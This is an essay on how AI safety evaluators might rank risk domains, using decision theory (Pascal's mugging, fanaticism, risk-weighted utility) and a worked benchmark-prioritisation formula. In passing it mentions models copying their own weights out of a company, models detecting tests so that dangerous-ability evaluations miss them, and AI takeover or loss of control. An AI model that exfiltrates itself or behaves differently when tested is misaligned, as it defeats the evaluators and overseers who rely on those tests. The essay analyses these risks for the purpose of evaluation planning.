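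The code's deadlines for reporting incidents come closer to a ranking. A company has two days to report that its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, and ten days for a death. A company must therefore report a model that has escaped and hurt nobody five days sooner than one that has killed someone. However, these deadlines probably reflect how quickly the authorities would have to respond, and the code doesn't rate the relative importance of the incidents.

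## How can a ranking give extinction extra weight without ignoring everything else?

A company or evaluator that openly stated an existential weight would face a problem that the vague rules avoid, because a large enough weight decides the ranking by itself. If extinction has a probability p above zero and a bounded domain has D expected deaths, any weight above D ÷ (p × 8,000,000,000) ranks extinction above that domain.

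The largest published estimates of future lives imply a weight of about 10²⁶. With that weight, an extinction risk of 1 in 10³⁰ a year scores 800,000, a thousand times domain B's score. At 1 in 10²⁰, it outranks an attack certain to kill a billion people. No evidence could show that a risk is that small, so an evaluator who used this weight would never have a reason to test for chemical weapons.

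### How a tiny chance takes over

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, illustrates this problem with a story. A mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal can expect an average return of 100 happy days for giving up a wallet worth one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

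Pascal can reply that bigger promises are harder to believe, as he does while the mugger is still offering money. This protects him only if his confidence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and the mugger can always name a larger number.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague is coming, and that buying the stranger a pint would pay the electricity bill of the only laboratory with a vaccine. The descendant gives the plague a chance of 1 in a billion and the rest of the story 1 in a million. The pint therefore has a 1 in a quadrillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future lives, or ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still well worth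 the price of a pint.

The stranger adds that every choice has such stakes. Driving to a shop near an embassy might mean crashing into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, but he has no reason to think the two risks are exactly equal. Evaluators could meet the same trick in a planning meeting, where anyone who wants hours for a favourite project can describe some way it could affect the risk of extinction. If extinction gets enough weight, even an unbelievable story could justify the hours.

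Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any sure benefit and any chance above zero, that chance of some larger benefit would be better than the sure one. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks every way of avoiding it is worse. He also distrusts the instinct that it must be absurd, since people handle small chances badly. In one study, many respondents judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. These mistakes show that people neglect some chances they should take seriously, but not that a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ is one of them.

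Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why fanaticism is hard to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems a good trade, and so does each later one, which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by 0.1% of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises a number of years with 50,000 zeros but has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and the holder dies that night.

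There are three ways to respond. A reckless person makes all the trades. A timid person refuses one of them, even though it offers a far better prize for a tiny extra risk. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to accept.

The paradox doesn't apply to every small risk. Kokotajlo (2018) thinks it would be naive to put extinction first if the chance were one in a quadrillion, but also naive to dismiss long-term projects as Pascal's muggings. Most views that rule out those projects also rule out fastening a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. Domain A's chance of 1 in 10 million a year is small but still a billion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger.

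### The price of a limit or a floor

One way to avoid fanaticism is to set a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Improvements near the limit then barely count. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life come very close to it. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives 10 billion happy years and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. With the limit, the first toss comes out better, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years.

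A limit can also make the value of helping people depend on events nobody on Earth can affect. If wonderful lives in other galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter.

For extinction, the limit would cap how bad an outcome can count as being, which would encourage people to gamble. Suppose one disaster counts as 90% as bad as possible, and a second is a trillion times larger but can't count as more than 100%. An 89% chance of the second then counts as less bad than the certainty of the first, so under the limit people should prefer to risk the larger disaster. Beckstead and Thomas consider this even less plausible than extreme caution about good outcomes. An evaluator who compares extinction with a chemical attack may never face such a choice, but one who compares it with an endless and miserable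 dictatorship might.

Another option is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some floor. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions three proposals. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks people may reasonably differ on the floor. At 1 in 10 million, domain A is below the first two floors and far above the third. At 0.1%, it is above all three.

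The answer also depends on how people divide up time. A chance of 1 in 10 million a year is about 1 in 100,000 a century, which is above Condorcet's floor. A chance of 0.1% a year is about 1 in 365,000 a day, which is below it. Kosonen points out that a pandemic is extremely unlikely to destroy humanity between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055, but that it would be mad to ignore pandemics for that reason.

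A more careful version, tail discounting, lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the unlikely extremes at each end. Splitting the risk by the hour then makes no difference. Extinction would probably still count, because a future of endless suffering would be worse. But someone who follows this rule can pay for something they could have kept for free.

A floor can also lead a group to do nothing about a danger it could easily prevent. Kosonen imagines many asteroid defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting an approaching asteroid. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires. Evaluators could make the same mistake. If 10,000 tests each have a 1 in 1 million chance of preventing extinction, their combined chance is about 1%, but a team using Condorcet's floor would skip its own test. The team could avoid this by applying the floor to the whole field's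 combined chance of success.

Accepting fanaticism causes problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who accepts it will prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite one. They imagine a future society that has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that infinite benefits are impossible. It could build a utopia, but it would instead spend nearly all its resources looking for a way to produce infinite benefits, and would keep looking even as success came to seem less likely.

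### Can caution favour extinction?

Caution may not lead people to put extinction first, even though cautious people care more than others about avoiding the worst. The best-developed theory of such caution, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less. It doesn't prevent fanaticism, because a good enough outcome can outweigh everything else even when its chance is heavily discounted. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that the theory can make human extinction something to work towards.

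Pettigrew illustrates Buchak's theory with Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. At one nature reserve, she has an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none. If she is moderately cautious, she might treat this as no better than a guaranteed 35. The theory represents her caution with a function R, which adjusts the chance of getting at least a given amount. Here R(x) = x¹·⁵, so a 50% chance counts as about 35%.

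Pettigrew then considers four futures and two charities, one working for a long and happy future and the other for a painless end to humanity. Values are in years of extremely happy life, and the last two columns show how a donation changes each probability, in parts per 10 billion.

| Future | Value | Chance now | Donation for a happy future | Donation for a painless end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 1 million | +3 | −2 |
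| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹³ | Almost all the rest | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 1 billion | +1 | −2 |

Pettigrew assumes that work on survival also makes a miserable future slightly more likely, because an attempt to make the future both long and happy may only make it long. The first donation is still clearly good on expected value, since it gains 3 billion years through the happy future and loses 1 billion through the miserable one.

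Sheila's caution reverses the result. The happy future starts with a chance of 1 in 1 million, where R reduces each small increase to about 0.0015 of its size, while an increase in the chance of the worst future counts for 1.5 times its size. The gain therefore shrinks to 4.5 million years and the loss grows to 1.5 billion. Sheila should prefer doing nothing to the first donation, and the second donation to either.

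Pettigrew thinks this may apply even to people who aren't cautious. In one example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous slope. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm others, the preferences of the more cautious among them should count for more. Many future people will be cautious too. He presents this as a plausible problem for longtermists rather than a definitive case for ending humanity.

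Someone could avoid the conclusion by valuing art and science for their own sake, which would make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. Pettigrew finds this a little ad hoc. Critics can also reject Buchak's theory, which has an awkward result when Sheila plans two trips. She chooses a sure 49 species each time, for a total of 98. The two risky reserves would together guarantee 100, because one has 100 species exactly when the other has none. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she will plan ahead and get 100.

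The weakest step, at least for AI, is the assumption about misery. On Pettigrew's figures, work on survival is worth doing only if it raises the chance of a happy future more than a thousand times as much as it raises the chance of a miserable one. Building bunkers might not meet that condition, since bunkers help people survive whether the future is happy or miserable. But an AI takeover could itself begin a long and miserable future. A test that helps prevent a takeover could therefore lower the chance of both extinction and misery, in which case caution is a reason to run the test. In a 2019 lecture, Buchak argued, contrary to Pettigrew, that the same theory requires people to spend a fixed sum on averting extinction before improving health today.

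### Five rules for A and B

Evaluators have to plan their work before philosophers settle these questions. The table applies five possible rules to domains A and B, first with A's extinction risk at 1 in 10 million a year and then at 0.1% a year. A has 8 million expected deaths at the higher risk, and B has 800 in both cases. The weights, floor and shares are illustrative.

| Rule | A at 1 in 10 million | A at 0.1% |
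|---|---|---|
| One score, with a weight of 1,000 | A first, by 800,000 to 800 | A first, by 8 billion to 800 |
| One score, with the weight capped at 10 | A first, by 8,000 to 800 | A first, by 80 million to 800 |
| Strict priority for existential risks above 1 in 1 million a year; otherwise count deaths | Tie at 800 | A first, whatever B's death toll |
| Fixed shares of 100 hours: 40 for a view that counts future lives, 60 for one that counts only people alive now | 70 hours on A, 30 on B | 100 hours on A |
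| A profile with no single score | No order | No order |

At 0.1%, every rule that gives an answer favours A, and so does a plain count of deaths. The choice of rule matters when A is improbable or B is far deadlier than it is here.

A single weighted score is easy to apply and check, but small exaggerations can change it greatly. With a weight of 1,000, anyone who persuades the team that a chemical attack has a 1 in 800,000 chance of leading to extinction raises B's score from 800 to 800,800. The team would have to examine every such claim as carefully as its main estimates.

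A cap makes this kind of exaggeration less rewarding. With a cap of 10, the same story raises B's score only to 8,800. The cap also puts B first once A's chance drops below 1 in 100 million, so very remote risks lose priority without a sudden cut-off. The size of the cap is arbitrary, though, and people will argue for whichever cap favours their own domain. A cap can also hide real differences, because a permanent catastrophe that deserves a weight of 20 and one that deserves 2,000 would both get 10. Nor does capping the weight correct an inflated probability.

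Strict priority has the most extreme failures. Suppose A has a 2 in 1 million chance of causing extinction, which equals 16,000 expected deaths, and B's attack is certain to kill 100 million people. A still ranks first. If new evidence then lowers A's chance to 0.9 in 1 million, A falls below the floor and ranks far below B. The floor is also easy to manipulate. A team could combine ten unrelated extinction risks, each with a chance of 1 in 5 million, into one domain with a chance of 2 in 1 million. It could also get a risk over the floor by quoting its chance per century. To prevent this, the rule would need a fixed period and a fixed list of domains, agreed before anyone made an estimate.

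Fixed shares deal with disagreement about ethics. A moral view that a team considers 1% likely might get one hour in 100, however much is at stake according to that view. If the team instead averaged the weights that different views support, the largest weight would dominate. Giving a 1% chance to a view that supports a weight of 10²⁶ would make the average at least 10²⁴. Beckstead and Thomas show more generally that even a slight belief in a fanatical view makes a person fanatical if every moral view the person takes seriously ranks risky options by expected utility, and the person's own preferences do the same and respect whatever those views agree on.

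However, giving each moral view a fixed share of hours doesn't guarantee work in every domain. When A's chance is 1 in 10 million, A and B are equally good on the view that counts only people alive now, so the team divides that view's 60 hours equally between them. At 0.1%, A is better on that view too, and B gets nothing unless work on B is about 10,000 times as effective. A team that wants to keep some work on chemical weapons would have to reserve hours for that domain. Shares can also outlast the reasons for them, and a faction could claim two shares by presenting one view as two slightly different ones.

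A profile describes each domain on several dimensions and leaves the reader to weigh them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven, including whether people intend the harm, whether the AI system causes it by succeeding or by failing, and whether it comes from one system or several interacting. These dimensions help people choose remedies. For example, checking customers' identities can stop deliberate misuse but not an accident. None measures how many people would die or whether the survivors could recover, so they can't rank A and B. A profile meant for ranking might look like this.

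| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 1 in 10 million | 8% |
| Expected deaths | 800 | 800 |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 10,000 |
| Could humanity recover? | No | Yes |
| How closely can tests track the danger? | Loosely | Closely |

If A's chance rises to 0.1%, its expected deaths become 8 million, but B is still more likely and easier to test for, so the profile still doesn't rank the two. The profile's weakness is that a company can stress permanence one year and measurability the next without breaking any rule. But it shows readers which facts a score combines, so a team could publish a profile beside its scores.

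### A ranking of AI safety benchmarks

A real ranking shows how much depends on the inputs. In November 2024, a group of researchers tried to work out which new AI safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) would prevent the most harm. They started from a table by a French organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which gives each risk a typical bad outcome, the probability of that outcome and a severity score. The researchers then rated how well existing benchmarks cover each risk, from 0 to 10, and calculated

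need for a new benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − coverage)

They examined more than 30 risks. The table shows eight of them.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online echo chambers | 75% | 30 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 65% | 20 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 3 | 112 |
| Gradual loss of control | 60% | 50 | 7 | 90 |
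| Unemployment | 50% | 20 | 2 | 80 |
| Manipulation of elections | 50% | 20 | 4 | 60 |
| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 8 | 45 |
| Suffering on a massive scale | 5% | 200 | 6 | 40 |

Loss of control has the highest expected severity, at 30, but the fourth-highest need. An existential weight above 2.5 would rank it first. A weight of 10 would raise its need to 900, four times that of echo chambers.

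But the severity scale needs checking before anyone adds a weight. The typical case of loss of control, in which people gradually lose their power to make decisions and are "asphyxiated", scores 50, while a world in which AI-generated misinformation makes up 30% of online content scores 20. If the loss-of-control case means that everyone dies, a 60% chance of it is 4.8 billion expected deaths, and no plausible harm from misinformation comes within a factor of 2.5 of that. If it means something milder, most of its score shouldn't get an existential weight. If a tenth of the harm is permanent, for example, and only that tenth is weighted, the weight has to exceed 16 to put loss of control first.

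Using one typical case for each risk also hides rare disasters. People could probably correct most failures of control, so a typical case might leave out extinction altogether, and then giving extinction extra weight would have no effect on the score.

The coverage ratings, which the researchers call subjective, affect the ranking just as much. The researchers gave loss of control a 7, mainly because of one Anthropic study of sabotage, although they knew of hardly any other work on the subject and called urgently for more. A rating of 2 would have put loss of control first, with a score of 240, even without any existential weight.

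A reader pointed out that the list also omits the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve AI, which would make every other risk worse. The researchers agreed and suggested raising each probability to allow for it. This could change the order, because the probability of misinformation, at 85%, can rise by less than a fifth, while that of massive suffering, at 5%, could rise twentyfold.

### What a test can change

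A deeper problem with the formula is that it assumes a new benchmark would remove whatever part of the risk existing ones miss. A benchmark can reduce risk only by leading someone to make a different decision. For example, the researchers suggest measuring echo chambers by having a language model classify the politics of the posts that social media sites recommend. Even a perfect measurement would help only if it led a company or regulator to change the recommendations.

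Evaluation effort shouldn't depend only on how severe a risk is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it without safeguards would kill L people in expectation. The safeguards would prevent all those deaths but delay medical advances that would have saved 30 people. A perfect test would show whether the model has the ability.

First suppose that the company makes the best choice it can with the information it has. Without the test, it compares an expected loss of 0.1 × L from releasing the model without safeguards with the 30 lives lost by adding them. With the test, it adds safeguards only if the model is dangerous, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3 lives. Now suppose that the company adds safeguards only if a test has shown the danger.

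| Expected deaths if a dangerous model has no safeguards (L) | Lives the test saves if the company always makes the best choice | Lives the test saves if the company acts only on proof |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 17 |
| 300 | 27 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 997 |
| 1 million | 27 | 99,997 |

The test's value to the careful company stops rising at 27, because above 300 deaths the company would add the safeguards even without the test. The test can then only spare it an unnecessary precaution. The test's value to the company that waits for proof keeps rising with severity, and an existential weight would raise it further. Tests for extinction risks are therefore most valuable where developers would otherwise go ahead without safeguards. Where a developer would take precautions anyway, an evaluator might do more good by checking whether the precautions work.

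An unreliable test can be worse than no test. Suppose the test misses the dangerous ability half the time, perhaps because the model detects that it is being tested, and the careful company drops its safeguards whenever the test finds nothing. If L is 1 million, this policy saves about 28 lives through faster medical progress but loses 50,000. The company should therefore keep its safeguards whatever the result, but then the test has no effect on its decision. Tests for loss of control are especially likely to miss dangerous abilities, so a team that ranks loss of control first may still need to spend its early hours checking whether its tests are reliable.

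Evaluators usually learn less from each further test in the same domain. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model can copy itself to another computer, and that each test gives the right answer 80% of the time. One positive result raises their estimate to 80%. A second raises it to 94% and a third to 98.5%, provided that the tests don't share the same faults. If the company will add safeguards once the estimate reaches 75%, only the first result changes what it does.

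For this reason, an evaluator may learn more from a first, crude test of whether an AI system misleads its supervisors than from another test of hacking, which evaluators already measure in dozens of ways, even if hacking is the greater danger this year. The crude test also shows what a better one would need, and a clear negative result could justify moving the domain down the list. These benefits depend on being able to tell what a result means. The benchmark researchers called the concentration of power in AI companies "unassessable" and gave it a coverage rating of 0, which raised its need for a benchmark to the second highest in their table, but the difficulty of assessing it could also be a reason to expect little from a benchmark.
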